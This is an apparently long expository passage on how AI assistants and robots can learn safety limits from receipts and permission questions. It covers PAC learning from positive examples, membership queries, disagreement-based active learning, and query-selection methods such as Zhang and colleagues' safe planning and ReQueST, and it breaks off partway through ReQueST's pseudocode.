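Suppose each month is plotted as a point (electronics spending, restaurant spending), and every month on record lies on a circle of radius $500 around the origin. The records include ($500, $0), ($480, $140), ($300, $400) and ($0, $500), but not ($400, $300), which is on the same circle. The rule 0.8 × electronics + 0.6 × restaurants ≤ 499 permits every month on record and forbids the missing one, for which the weighted sum is exactly 500. Raising the cut-off to 501 permits the missing month as well. Both rules fit the records, so a learner that must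 not wrongly permit a month has to forbid the missing one.

More records don't help, because a straight line can always separate one point on a circle from any finite number of others. If the household's spending kept falling on that circle, the assistant would forbid every new month that didn't exactly repeat an old one, even after seeing 10,000 months. Half-planes have a low VC dimension, but the VC dimension of their intersections is unbounded, because these intersections include polygons with any number of sides, which can contain any subset of a finite set of points on a circle and exclude the rest.

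The same difficulty affects other rules that weigh features against one another. Shvaytser (1990), in *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples*, gave a criterion for classes that cannot be learned from a polynomial number of permitted examples. The criterion applies to majority votes and neural networks with a single threshold unit.

The circle is a worst case, though. If the months were scattered across the whole permitted region, the polygon around them would soon cover most of it, at least when there are only two quantities. Valiant's model requires a guarantee that holds for any pattern of examples, and receipts alone can't provide one for trade-offs.

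### Three corners

Hanneke and colleagues proved in May 2026 that asking questions solves this problem. Their method for two quantities starts from the polygon that a rubber band would form around the recorded months. At one corner of the polygon, the learner extends the two sides that meet there and draws a third line to form a triangle around all the records. It asks whether the three corners of the triangle are permitted. If all three are, so is everything inside the triangle, because a half-plane that contains three points also contains the triangle between them. If any answer is no, the learner tries another corner of the polygon.

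One of the corners has to work. If the true boundary line were moved towards the polygon without turning, it would first touch the polygon at a corner. Neither of the sides that meet at that corner leads back towards the boundary, so a triangle that starts there can't cross it. The learner doesn't know in advance which corner this is, but it will recognise a suitable triangle from three yes answers.

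The triangle helps because it has only three sides, so one that contains many random records will probably contain most future ones too. A polygon can add a corner for every record, so it may fit the records perfectly and still exclude nearly all future ones. On the circle, the triangle leaves out only the arcs in a few of the gaps between neighbouring records. Those gaps shrink as records accumulate, so the assistant now improves with experience.

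For d quantities, the method replaces the triangle with its d-dimensional equivalent, which has d + 1 corners. Leaving aside constant factors, the bounds are:

permitted examples: (d² log d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

questions: d³ log³ d · log(1/(εδ))

The number of examples still grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, while the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The learner therefore still needs the examples, but the questions let it generalise from ones that would otherwise have been almost worthless. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that any method needs a number of examples or questions at least proportional to d, which is far below what theirs uses. With many quantities, their method may also have to consider an enormous number of candidate shapes, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

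The guarantee may disappear if the learner can ask only about cases that could occur. On the circle, when the recorded months are close together, the sides that meet at a corner are almost in line, and at least one far corner of the triangle may represent a negative amount of spending, which nobody can judge to be all right or not. Hanneke and colleagues proved that the guarantee can be lost in this way for linear limits on yes-or-no features. A learner can learn such a limit if it can ask about in-between values, such as a purchase that is 40% refundable, but not if it is confined to real combinations of features, because a linear rule can forbid any one combination and permit all the others.

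### Short certificates

The three corners are an example of what Hanneke and colleagues call a query compression scheme. Such a scheme certifies any set of permitted cases with a series of questions, each of which may depend on the previous answers, such that every candidate rule that agrees with all the answers permits the whole set. With a single cut-off, one question about the largest receipt certifies all the others. Separate caps need at most one question per cap, and every question can be about a case in the receipts. The learner already knows those answers, which also shows why watching is enough.

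They proved that a class of limits on d yes-or-no features is learnable in Valiant's model if and only if every set of cases that some rule in the class permits has a certificate whose length is polynomial in d. (Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time and to output a rule from the original class. Hanneke and colleagues dropped both requirements.)

Short certificates are enough for a learner that collects receipts, asks the questions in their certificate, and permits the closure. If the answers are truthful, the closure contains nothing forbidden, and by the definition of a certificate it contains every receipt. Writing down q questions about d features, with their answers, takes only about q(d + 1) bits, so there are relatively few sets the learner could end up permitting. With enough receipts, it is unlikely that one of those sets contains every receipt and still misses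 more than a share ε of future permitted cases.

The converse, which is harder to prove, means that no method using examples and membership queries will work where short certificates don't exist.

For a certificate, the learner only has to establish that a region around its experience is safe. It doesn't have to locate the limit, as the halving procedure at the start of this section does. An assistant whose household never spends more than $420 can do its job without finding out that the limit is $600.

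### One forbidden case

Now suppose the household permits every product except one, which contains something a child is allergic to. The candidate rules are "buy anything" and, for each product, "buy anything but this". This class is very simple, with a VC dimension of 1. Yet Hanneke and colleagues proved that when the number of possible cases is infinite, no finite number of receipts and membership queries is enough to learn it in Valiant's model.

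For example, suppose there are a million products, one of them forbidden at random, and the household buys all the others equally often. The assistant has 1,000 receipts and asks 1,000 questions. The receipts rule out at most 1,000 products, so at least 999,000 could still be the forbidden one. The assistant has about a 0.1% chance of asking about the forbidden product. Otherwise every answer is yes, and the assistant ends up with the same rule whichever product is forbidden. If it may wrongly forbid only 1% of products, its rule can forbid about 10,000, and the chance that these include the right one is about 1%. The assistant therefore succeeds at most 1.1% of the time, and a larger catalogue brings that limit closer to 1%.

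Random labelled cases would do better by the ordinary measure of accuracy. If the household often tries to buy the forbidden product, the product will soon appear among the labelled cases. If the household rarely tries to buy it, permitting it causes few errors. But with an allergy, one error may be enough to cause harm.

An isolated exception is easier to find if another part of the limit helps locate it. In a variation on an example by Hanneke and colleagues, a delivery robot works on an endless street. It may call at every house but one, and it may use the pavement only from that house onwards. Receipts from permitted calls can't reveal the forbidden house in advance, and neither can a few questions about whether the robot may call at particular houses. But asking whether it may use the pavement outside number 40 shows which side of number 40 the forbidden house is on. With more questions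 like this, the robot can keep halving the range, as in the spending example. It searches only among the houses in its records, and unless it happens to find the forbidden one, it avoids every house in the gap where that house must be.

### The fewest yes-or-no questions

In the allergy example, the learner could ask a better question, such as "Is the product a food?" This is not a membership query, because it isn't about whether one particular case is permitted. In *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) worked out how much a learner could gain if it could ask any yes-or-no question about the limit.

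The lower bound comes from counting. There are only 2ᵏ possible sequences of k yes-or-no answers, so a learner that doesn't use randomness can arrive at no more than 2ᵏ different rules. Suppose the learner knows how often each kind of case will come up. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of rules needed so that every candidate rule differs from at least one of them in at most a share ε of cases. The learner then needs log₂ N(ε) questions, rounded up, and that number is also enough. Allowing it to use randomness and fail half the time hardly lowers the bound.

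For a million products with at most one exception, the bound is 20 questions, while membership queries might take almost a million. For the spending limit, other kinds of question do no better than membership queries. If purchases are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, a list of about 500 cut-offs is enough to come within $1 of every possible limit, and the bound is nine questions. Nine membership queries that each halve the range are also enough, because they leave a range of $1.95, whose midpoint is within 98 cents of the true limit. The original example needed a tenth question because it had to avoid false permissions, and guessing the midpoint could set the limit too high.

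These figures assume the learner knows which cases will come up. Kulkarni and colleagues proved that without this knowledge or any examples, yes-or-no questions can teach only a finite class of rules, even if the learner can ask any question it likes. The possible cut-offs form an infinite class unless the assistant rounds them to the nearest cent. Random examples help by showing the learner where accuracy matters.

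### When future cases could be anything

After the ten questions, the assistant knows that the limit lies between $599.61 and $600.59. If the household then takes out a subscription at exactly $600 a month, and the payment makes up 5% of its purchases, the assistant could be wrong about 5% of purchases despite knowing the limit to within a dollar. More questions would narrow the range but not eliminate it, so an adversary could always choose a new subscription price inside it.

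In *On the Sample Complexity of PAC-Learning Using Random and Chosen Examples*, Eisenberg and Rivest (1990) proved a theorem that confirms this worry. Their learner sees random labelled cases, may also make membership queries, and knows nothing about the distribution of future cases. If every rule in a class has others arbitrarily close to it, as with cut-offs, rectangles and half-spaces, the learner must still see at least on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) cases in total, counting both random and chosen ones. For a class of fixed complexity, queries can therefore improve on the bound for random labelled cases alone by at most a constant factor.

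Eisenberg (1992) gives the proof in a thesis of the same title. The adversary picks a case on which two nearly identical rules disagree and makes it a fraction ε of all the cases that occur. A learner that draws m random cases misses it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, and its queries are unlikely to include that case because the rules agree almost everywhere else. In the $600 subscription example, the learner needs 59 random purchases for a 95% chance of seeing the payment at least once.

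The picture changes if the learner knows that the distribution is smooth, meaning that no small range of cases is too likely. Put the possible limits on a scale from 0 to 1, and let s be a known number such that any interval of length a contains at most a share s × a of future cases. For a single cut-off, the two kinds of learner then need:

random labelled cases alone: more than (1/4ε) ln(1/δ)

membership queries: log₂(s/ε)

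With s = 2, an error ε of 0.1% and 95% confidence, a learner that only watches needs about 750 cases, while one that asks needs 11 questions. Eisenberg proved that no deterministic learner can succeed with fewer than log₂(s/ε) membership queries. Smoothness alone helps the learner that only watches very little, because the number of cases it needs still grows with 1/ε.

Eisenberg extended the method to linear limits on an n-dimensional simplex, which can represent the ways of dividing a fixed budget among n + 1 categories. For each category, the learner first asks whether it may put the whole budget there. Then, for every pair of categories with different answers, it repeatedly halves the range of splits between the two where the limit could lie. This takes at most n²(log₂(s/ε) + 4) questions, or about 1,500 for 11 categories with the same s and ε as before. Making the result ten times as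 accurate adds only about 330 questions, whereas the lower bound for random labelled cases would rise tenfold.

Household spending isn't smooth, because prices bunch at round numbers and just below them, and regular bills repeat to the cent. A robot's distance from a staircase is more likely to be smooth, because a robot usually has no reason to stop at exactly the same millimetre repeatedly. Even for spending, an assistant can look through its receipts for repeated prices and ask about those still in doubt, so a record of past cases helps it choose questions as well as set a lower bound on the limit.

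### Learning without questions

If nobody is available to answer, a learner could accept a few false permissions and try to learn from permitted examples alone, but this helps less than one might expect. The positive-only model that Ben-David and colleagues study counts both kinds of error over all future cases, permitted and forbidden. Success requires the intersections of the candidate rules to have a finite VC dimension, which is almost the same condition as before, so half-planes still fail. A learner with no information about forbidden cases "can control false positives only through the structure of the class", as *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) puts it.

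The problem becomes harder if the learner has to output one of the original candidate rules, for example because a settings page can store only a single formula. Ben-David and colleagues showed in June 2026 that this requires the class to have a finite VC dimension and to meet a second condition. For every η > 0 and any set of permitted examples, there must be a list of candidate rules that all permit those examples, with no case outside the closure permitted by more than a share η of the list. The length of the list may depend only on η. A rule picked at random from the list is then unlikely to permit any particular unproven case. Some classes are learnable in this way only if the learner makes random choices. For learners that don't, the November 2026 paper shows that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't settle what is learnable, though this matters more for logic than for building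 an assistant.

Cases without labels are a more practical substitute for questions. Suppose the assistant has the household's receipts and a random sample of everything the household considered buying, with no verdicts attached. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) analyses a simple method for this situation. Among the rules that permit every purchase on the receipts, the learner chooses the one that permits the fewest unlabelled cases. If the household often considered purchases above $600 but no receipt is that large, the learner sets a cut-off that excludes those purchases. For any class of finite VC dimension v, including half-spaces, the method needs on the order of v/ε receipts and v/ε unlabelled cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. For classes such as half-planes, no number of receipts can replace the unlabelled cases.

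This method allows false permissions, and it depends on the receipts being a random sample of everything permitted. If the household rarely buys expensive things because it doesn't like them, the assistant may mistake a preference for a limit, as inverse constraint learning can. Mansouri and Ben-David also studied receipts that over-represent some permitted purchases. In the worst case, the number of examples required then grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a purchase.

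In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) let the unlabelled cases come from a different source, such as a shop's whole customer base. In the simplest version of their condition, no kind of purchase may be more than 1/σ times as common in the household as in this reference sample, for some known σ. Every class of finite VC dimension v can then be learned from about v/(εσ)² receipts and as many reference cases, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If the household is up to ten times as likely as other customers to make some kinds of purchase, the bound is multiplied by 100.

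## How to choose the next question

Ten questions were enough to find the spending limit because the assistant always asked about the middle of the remaining range. Few limits have such an obvious middle, so a learner needs a general way to pick its next question. If it will use the limit for many tasks, it should try to shrink the version space quickly. If it has only one task, it may only need to ask about possible limits that could block that task.

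### Halving the version space

Suppose the learner has a finite list of candidate rules and the person always answers correctly. For each case it might ask about, the learner counts the surviving rules that permit the case and those that forbid it. The answer will eliminate one of these groups. The learner can't tell which, so it chooses the case for which the smaller group is as large as possible:

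```
V ← all candidate rules
while V contains more than one rule:
    for each case x that the learner may ask about:
        p(x) ← number of rules in V that permit x
        f(x) ← number of rules in V that forbid x
    ask about the x with the largest min(p(x), f(x))
    V ← the rules in V that agree with the answer
```

*Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) applies this method to rules that decide by a series of yes-or-no tests. Exact counting is usually infeasible, so an approximate counting program estimates p(x) and f(x). If each question nearly halves the version space, the learner needs about log₂ N questions, where N is the initial number of candidates.

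If a spending limit is a whole number of dollars from $0 to $1,023, there are 1,024 candidate rules. An assistant that always asks about the middle of the remaining range halves the candidates with each answer, so it finds the limit in ten questions. If instead exactly one product in a catalogue of 1,024 is forbidden, there are also 1,024 candidate rules, but only one of them forbids any given product. Each "yes" therefore eliminates a single rule, and the assistant may need as many as 1,023 questions, or 512.5 on average if every product is equally likely to be the forbidden one. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) uses the reverse of this example, with one permitted case among n, to show that some simple classes of rules require on the order of n questions.

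The difference shows up in the information that each answer carries. If a share χ of the surviving rules permits a case, and all the rules are equally likely, the expected information in the answer is

H(χ) = −χ log₂ χ − (1 − χ) log₂(1 − χ) bits.

An even split gives one bit. The first question about the catalogue gives about 0.011 bits, and the assistant needs ten bits altogether.

A question can be useful even if it splits the rules unevenly. If every question removes at least a share β of the candidates, then t questions leave at most (1 − β)ᵗ of them, as *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026) notes. With 1,024 rules, a learner that always removes at least a quarter needs no more than 22 questions, and one that always removes at least a tenth needs no more than 60. A learner can therefore choose a question that the person will find easier to answer over the one that splits the rules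 most evenly.

Learning theorists also use the name "halving" for a method in which the learner asks no questions. Littlestone used it in 1988 to limit the number of wrong predictions, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024). The learner predicts the verdict on each new case by majority vote of the surviving rules, then finds out whether it was right. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the rules, so 1,024 rules allow at most ten mistakes. With the catalogue, the learner makes at most one mistake, but that mistake will usually be to buy the forbidden product.

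### Two limits at once

A smaller version space doesn't always mean fewer errors. Freund, Seung and colleagues demonstrated this in *Information, prediction, and query by committee* with a guessing game much like the spending limit. Suppose the household has one cap for groceries and another for electronics, each somewhere between $0 and $1,000. A question about the middle of either range halves the version space, so the halving method allows the assistant to ask all ten of its questions about groceries. It would then know the grocery cap to within a dollar but have learned nothing about the electronics cap. Five questions about each would have narrowed both ranges to $31.25.

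Either way, the version space has shrunk to 1/1,024 of its original size. But suppose future purchases are split equally between the two categories, with prices spread evenly up to $1,000, and the assistant acts on a surviving rule picked at random. It will misjudge 16.7% of purchases after ten questions about groceries, but only about 1% after five questions about each category.

Query by committee avoids this problem by starting from cases that actually come up. The learner takes the next case, picks two surviving rules at random, and asks about the case only if the two rules give different verdicts. Once the range for groceries is narrow, two random rules will rarely disagree about a grocery purchase, so most questions will be about electronics. The method is also more likely to ask about cases that split the surviving rules fairly evenly, because the chance of asking about a case is 2χ(1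 − χ), where χ is the fraction of surviving rules that give one of the two verdicts.

Freund and colleagues proved that the error falls exponentially with the number of questions, as long as each answer yields some minimum amount of information on average. If that minimum is c bits, n answers yield about cn bits. They can't yield more than the labels of all m cases seen so far would, and that amount grows only with the logarithm of m. So the number of cases the learner skips between questions must grow exponentially. The learner skips a case when two rules drawn at random from the surviving ones agree on it, so longer gaps mean that the surviving rules rarely disagree. In this model the true rule is also a random draw from the surviving ones, so the chance that two of them disagree is the chance that the learner is wrong.

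For separate caps, each question yields about 0.84 bits of information on average, however many caps there are. For one class of limits that weigh quantities against each other, Freund and colleagues proved that the average never drops below about 0.67 bits. They assumed error-free answers, which they called unrealistic.

### Asking only where the rules disagree

It can be hard to pick a rule at random from a complicated version space. A simpler method, due to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, checks only whether the surviving rules are unanimous. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, sets it out in a form close to this:

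```
V ← all candidate rules
for each case x that comes up:
    if all rules in V give x the same verdict:
        adopt that verdict without asking
    else:
        ask whether x is permitted
        V ← the rules in V that agree with the answer
```

This would suit a purchasing assistant well. If it knows that the limit is at least $420 and below $800, it buys a $300 coat without asking and treats a $900 television as forbidden. For a $550 washing machine, it asks whether it may spend that much in general, not just on this purchase. As with the closure, the assistant never treats a forbidden purchase as permitted, as long as the answers are right and the true rule is among the candidates.

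The assistant asks about a purchase only if its price falls between the highest price approved so far and the lowest price rejected. If prices are spread evenly up to $1,000, the chance that it asks about the kth purchase is about 2/k, because that price must be closer to the limit than every earlier price on the same side. This adds up to roughly 14 questions over 1,000 purchases, which narrow the remaining range to about $2. Asking about the other 986 purchases would not narrow it further, because their answers follow from the earlier ones.

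Hanneke calls this the least one could expect of a learner that asks questions. The learner never asks for a verdict it could have worked out, but it doesn't look for informative cases. If the limit could be anywhere from $420 to $800, it will ask about a $425 purchase, although a "yes" would barely narrow the range. *Activized Learning* (2011) notes that such methods sometimes ask more questions than necessary, but that their guarantees are often surprisingly good for something so simple.

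### The disagreement coefficient

How many questions this method needs depends on how quickly the disagreement dies down as the surviving rules get closer to the truth. Let B(r) be the set of candidate rules that differ from the true rule on at most a share r of future cases, and let DIS(B(r)) be the set of cases on which any two of those rules disagree. The disagreement coefficient is

D = the supremum, over all r > 0, of P(DIS(B(r))) / r.

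The supremum is the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches. For the spending limit, with prices spread evenly up to $1,000, the rules that are wrong about at most 1% of purchases have cut-offs within $10 of the true one. They disagree only about purchases in a $20 band, which is 2% of the total. The ratio is the same for any smaller r, so D = 2. In the catalogue of 1,024 products, any two rules differ over two products, but every product is one that some pair of rules disagrees about. If the household buys all the products equally often, D = 512.

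Many limits lie between these extremes. Suppose a cleaning robot may run during one unbroken period between one midnight and the next. Hanneke gives the coefficient for such intervals as the larger of 4 and 1/w, where w is the length of the period as a fraction of the day. A permitted period of six hours or more therefore has a coefficient of 4, while a period of 15 minutes, or 1/96 of the day, has a coefficient of 96. In the second case, a rule that permits a different quarter of an hour misclassifies only about 2% of the day, and the robot would use most of its questions trying to find a single permitted moment. Watching one demonstration would supply that moment, and the robot could then use its questions to find the start and end of the period by repeated halving.

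If the limits are linear and pass through a fixed central point, and cases are spread evenly in all directions, the coefficient is between (π/4)√d and π√d, where d is the number of quantities. With 16 quantities, it is between about 3 and 13.

Hanneke proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after n questions is at most

2 exp( −n / (12D (d ln(22D) + ln(3n/δ))) ),

where d is now the VC dimension. Leaving aside constants and smaller factors, the learner needs about D × d × log(1/ε) questions to get its error down to ε. If the coefficient is finite, making the result ten times as accurate adds a roughly fixed number of questions.

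To prove this, let P be the share of cases on which the surviving rules disagree. All the questions are about those cases, and after roughly D × d questions, every surviving rule is wrong on at most 1/(2D) of those cases, or P/(2D) of all cases. By the definition of D, rules that close to the truth disagree on at most D × P/(2D) = P/2 of all cases. Each batch of about D × d questions therefore halves the share of cases on which the surviving rules disagree. For a finite list of rules, *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) gives a similar bound, proportional to D times the logarithm of the number of rules.

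The coefficient is better for comparing kinds of limit than for predicting how many questions a person will face. For a single cut-off, Hanneke's formula guarantees an error of 1% with 95% confidence only after about 2,000 questions, but the assistant above achieved a smaller error with about 14. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses the coefficient for comparison, as a measure of how difficult a learning problem is.

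### Real cases and invented ones

The coefficient also depends on how often each kind of case comes up, which the learner may not know in advance. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) showed that its largest possible value over all distributions equals a simpler quantity, the star number. This number is defined using a rule and a set of cases such that, for each case in the set, some other candidate rule differs from the first on that case and on no other case in the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set.

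For a single cut-off, the star number is 2, because changing the verdict on a price far from the cut-off also changes the verdict on every price in between. For the cleaning robot's permitted period, it is infinite, because the period could be short enough to contain any one moment on a list and none of the others. If the robot can assume that the period lasts at least six hours, the star number drops to between 8 and 10. Even a rough assumption about the shape of a limit can therefore save many questions.

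If the star number is finite, the number of questions grows with log(1/ε). If it is infinite, a learner that can ask only about cases from a sample needs on the order of 1/ε questions in the worst case, which is hardly better than using random labelled cases. Trade-offs between two or more quantities have an infinite star number because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others, as it can with the household's months.

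This result does not apply to trade-offs if the learner can invent cases. Wang and Dughmi note that such a learner can find any half-plane with a number of questions proportional to log(1/ε), by asking about points that are not in the sample. There is no proven equivalent of the star number that covers every kind of limit for this learner. Wang and Dughmi conjecture one, based on how easily questions can halve a set of surviving rules. They also mention Angluin's concern that people may find invented cases hard to judge.

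A compromise is to wait for a real case close enough to the one the learner would have invented. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, worked out when this is just as good as inventing cases for linear limits that depend only on the proportions between n quantities, such as a rule that restaurant spending may not exceed half of grocery spending. The conditions are that no single dividing line or plane through the origin contains a noticeable share of the cases, and that every combination of proportions, or its exact opposite, turns up occasionally. The learner then needs on the order of n log³ n × log(n/(εδ)) answers, which is close to the best possible.

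This requires the learner to look through more cases. With three or more quantities, Sharma proved that no number of cases fixed in advance is enough for every distribution that meets the conditions. The extra searching may be worthwhile, because a computer can search records without bothering anyone. But the guarantee doesn't apply to household spending, which doesn't meet the second condition. Grocery spending is never negative, so some combinations and their opposites never occur.

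### Questions that could change the plan

All of these methods try to learn the whole limit. But if the assistant's only task is to buy a $40 toaster, it has no reason to find out whether it may spend $550. Zhang and colleagues designed their 2018 method around the task. Their robot has to turn off a switch in a building whose features are free to change, locked or unknown.

The robot's planner leaves unknown features alone by treating them as locked. Let x(s, a) be the number of times that the robot expects to take action a in situation s, and let r(s, a) be the reward for doing so. The planner solves the problem:

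maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to x(s, a) = 0 in every situation s where a locked or unknown feature has changed.

Other equations keep the numbers consistent with how the robot can move. Because the condition is absolute, the robot won't dirty a carpet of unknown status, however large the reward. The plan stays safe even if a badly chosen question wastes the user's time.

The robot then works out which unknown features are relevant, meaning that the best plan would change them under at least one possible set of answers. In the example, the quickest route crosses a carpet. If the carpet is locked, the best plan moves the first box and opens a door. If that box is locked too, the robot moves a second box instead, and if both boxes are locked, it walks around them and opens the same door. So the carpet, the two boxes and the door are relevant. The building also contains a third box and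 another closed door, but no answer about them could improve the plan, so the robot never asks about them. The search for relevant features can take exponentially long, although in this example the algorithm could skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

### One question when a safe plan exists

The 2018 method is for a robot that already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once to look for a better one. Its question can cover up to k features, and the user says of each whether it is free. The robot judges a question by its worst-case regret. Let u(Q, C) be the value of the best safe plan after the robot has asked about the set of features Q, when C is the set of features that are really free. The regret is

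MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)],

where Q′ is any other question of the same size. It is the most that the robot could lose by not having asked a better question, and the robot picks the Q that makes it smallest.

This example adapts one from the Zhang and colleagues slides about the method. A robot has a safe route that costs 20. A second route costs 10 but crosses carpet 3. A third costs nothing but crosses carpets 1 and 2, and going around carpet 2 adds 1 to its cost. The robot may ask about two carpets.

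| Carpets in the question | Worst case | Robot's cost | Cost after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 locked, 3 free | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | All free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 free, 3 locked | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A greedy robot would ask about carpets 1 and 2 because they lie on the best route. But if carpet 1 is locked, the answer about carpet 2 is useless. By asking the better question, the robot gives up a possible gain of 1 in exchange for a fallback.

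In 1,500 simulated trials, Zhang and colleagues placed ten carpets at random in a 6×6 building, always leaving one route without any. Crossing a carpeted cell carried no penalty, and crossing any other cell carried a penalty of up to 1. They compared their method with five alternatives: an exhaustive search, a greedy method adapted from recommender systems, random questions about relevant carpets, random questions about any carpets, and no question. They scored each result from 0 (the smallest possible worst-case regret) to 1 (no useful question).

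Their method scored 0 every time, as the theory guarantees, and took far less computation than the exhaustive search. The greedy method was often just as good for small questions but fell behind as questions grew. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. Once the robot could ask about nearly all of the carpets, every method did well.

Planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic if the robot has some idea of what the user will say. Zhang and colleagues gave each carpet a known probability of being free and measured average regret. The greedy method did as well as theirs when that probability was near 1. When it was near 0, the choice of question hardly mattered, because the answer was nearly always no. Their method was still better at probabilities in between.

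### Finding a safe plan or proving there is none

If every route to the switch changes something of unknown status, the robot has no plan it knows is safe. In the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the robot then asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. It tries to keep the average number of questions low, and it needs to know the probability that each unknown feature is free.

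Their small example has four unknown features, one of which is irrelevant. Both routes to the switch change feature 1; one also changes feature 2, and the other also changes feature 3. Feature 1 could be a door that the robot has to open, and features 2 and 3 could be boxes blocking the two ways across the room behind it. The door is free with probability 0.5 and each box with probability 0.6.

An obvious approach is to take the plan most likely to be safe and ask first about the feature of that plan most likely to be free. Both plans have a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 probability of being safe, so the robot picks one and asks about its box.

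- If the first box is free (probability 0.6), the robot asks about the door, and that answer settles the matter after two questions.
- If the first box is locked (0.4), the robot asks about the second box. If the second is locked too (0.4), there is no safe plan, and the robot stops after two questions. If it is free (0.6), the robot has to ask about the door as well, which makes three.

The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) = 2.24 questions.

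The best order starts with the door. It is less likely to be free than a box, but a "no" rules out both plans. If the door is locked (probability 0.5), there is no safe plan, and the robot stops after one question. If it is free, the robot asks about a box and stops after two questions if that box is free (0.6), or after three if it has to ask about the other (0.4). The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 questions.

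Zhang and colleagues restated the task as two set-cover problems to find such questions without trying every order. In each problem, the aim is to pick at least one item from every set in a collection. The first collection lists the features each plan would change: {door, box 1} and {door, box 2}. If every one of these sets contains a locked feature, no safe plan exists. The second collection lists the smallest groups of features that would block every plan if they were all locked: {door} and {box 1, box 2}. If every one of these sets contains a free feature, the robot has a safe plan.

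The robot doesn't know in advance which collection it will be able to cover, so it scores each feature by the progress it can expect on both:

score = P(free) × (share of blocking groups that contain it) + P(locked) × (share of plans that contain it).

The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and each box scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The robot therefore starts with the door, which is the best choice.

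The score can favor a poor question when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the door is free with probability 0.9 and each box with probability 0.1, the door still scores higher, at 0.55 against 0.5, so the robot asks about it first and needs 2.71 questions on average. The chance that a safe plan exists is only 17%, and asking about the two boxes is usually the quickest way to prove that there is none. Starting with the boxes lowers the average to 2.09. Zhang and colleagues' second method finds this order. It estimates how many questions would remain after each possible answer, weighting the two collections by the probability that a safe plan exists.

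Both methods were tested in a 6×6 building with five walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, with 200 trials per setting. Both came close to the smallest possible average number of questions and beat the simpler alternatives, including the one that follows the most likely plan. The second method was slightly better and slightly slower. Finding the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. Each carpet can be free, locked or unknown, so there can be up to 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, states of knowledge to plan for.

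Another experiment varied the probability that carpets were free. Trying only to find a safe plan worked well when most carpets were free, and trying only to show that none existed worked well when most were locked. The two methods that combined these aims did well across the whole range. They also kept their advantage in a 10×10 building with 40 carpets, where the robot had five seconds to work out which sets it needed to cover. All of these experiments used a simulated user who never gave a wrong answer. They show that the robot chose its questions well, but they did not test whether a person could answer them.

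### The whole limit or the part in the way

With 40 carpets that are each independently free or locked, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, candidate rules. Each question about a carpet halves the version space, so even perfect halving takes 40 questions. If the robot only has to reach the switch, it can stop asking once it has found one permitted route. For a single errand under a complicated limit, the planning approach therefore requires fewer questions of the user.

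Its answers are less useful for later errands. In the example with the door, the robot has an even chance of stopping after one question, having learned nothing about the boxes. If its next errand involves moving one of them, it has to go back to the user. Under the assumption of independence, this doesn't increase the total number of questions, because the robot never asks about the same feature twice and can't need more questions over its lifetime than there are features. But somebody has to be available to answer whenever a new errand comes up.

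When one answer covers many cases, asking about well-chosen cases at the start can take fewer questions than asking only when a decision requires it. Permission to spend $550 without checking, for example, lets the assistant buy the washing machine and anything cheaper. An assistant that asks only when a purchase requires it will still learn the limit, but it will ask about 14 questions over 1,000 purchases, against ten if it had asked about well-chosen prices at the start. Zhang and colleagues' robot can't generalise in this way, because it can't apply permission to dirty one carpet to the next. They suggest that if all boxes are known to have the same status, the robot could ask about just one of them. A person who allows one dirty carpet probably feels much the same about others, so a practical system would need both a rule that connects similar cases and a plan that shows which of them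 matter.

With either approach, the learner can ask only about things it already represents. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone has given the robot the right features and that the user understands them. If those features include whether a door is open but nothing about the cat, the user may agree to an open door without thinking of the cat, and the planner will treat the cat's escape as safe.

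A learner with a narrow set of candidate rules may notice this kind of gap. If the user permits a $500 appliance but forbids $300 of gift cards, no single cut-off fits both answers, and the version space is empty. The assistant can then detect that its candidates were wrong, but only if it happened to ask about gift cards. The robot with independent features cannot detect a missing feature from any set of answers, because its candidates already include every combination of free and locked features.

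## Asking about imagined situations instead of entering them

Questions like "May I dirty this carpet?" and "May I spend $550?" are easy to put into words because somebody has already decided which features matter. Whether a robot is too close to a staircase is harder to describe. It depends on the robot's speed, direction and load, and most people would want to see the situation before judging it. The robot can show them without driving to the top step by using a world model, a program that learns from recordings to predict what the robot's camera would show after each action. It can then ask people about a video of the imagined situation. Nobody has to list the world model's features in advance, so a cat that appears in the recordings can also appear in the questions.

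### Composing a question

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed a method called ReQueST for a learner that knows neither how its environment works nor what its user wants. The learner composes trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. The user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and four neural networks learn to predict the marks:

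```
train a world model on recorded behaviour
repeat until the user is satisfied with the predicted marks:
    for each of four criteria J:
        compose the trajectory with the highest J + λ log p
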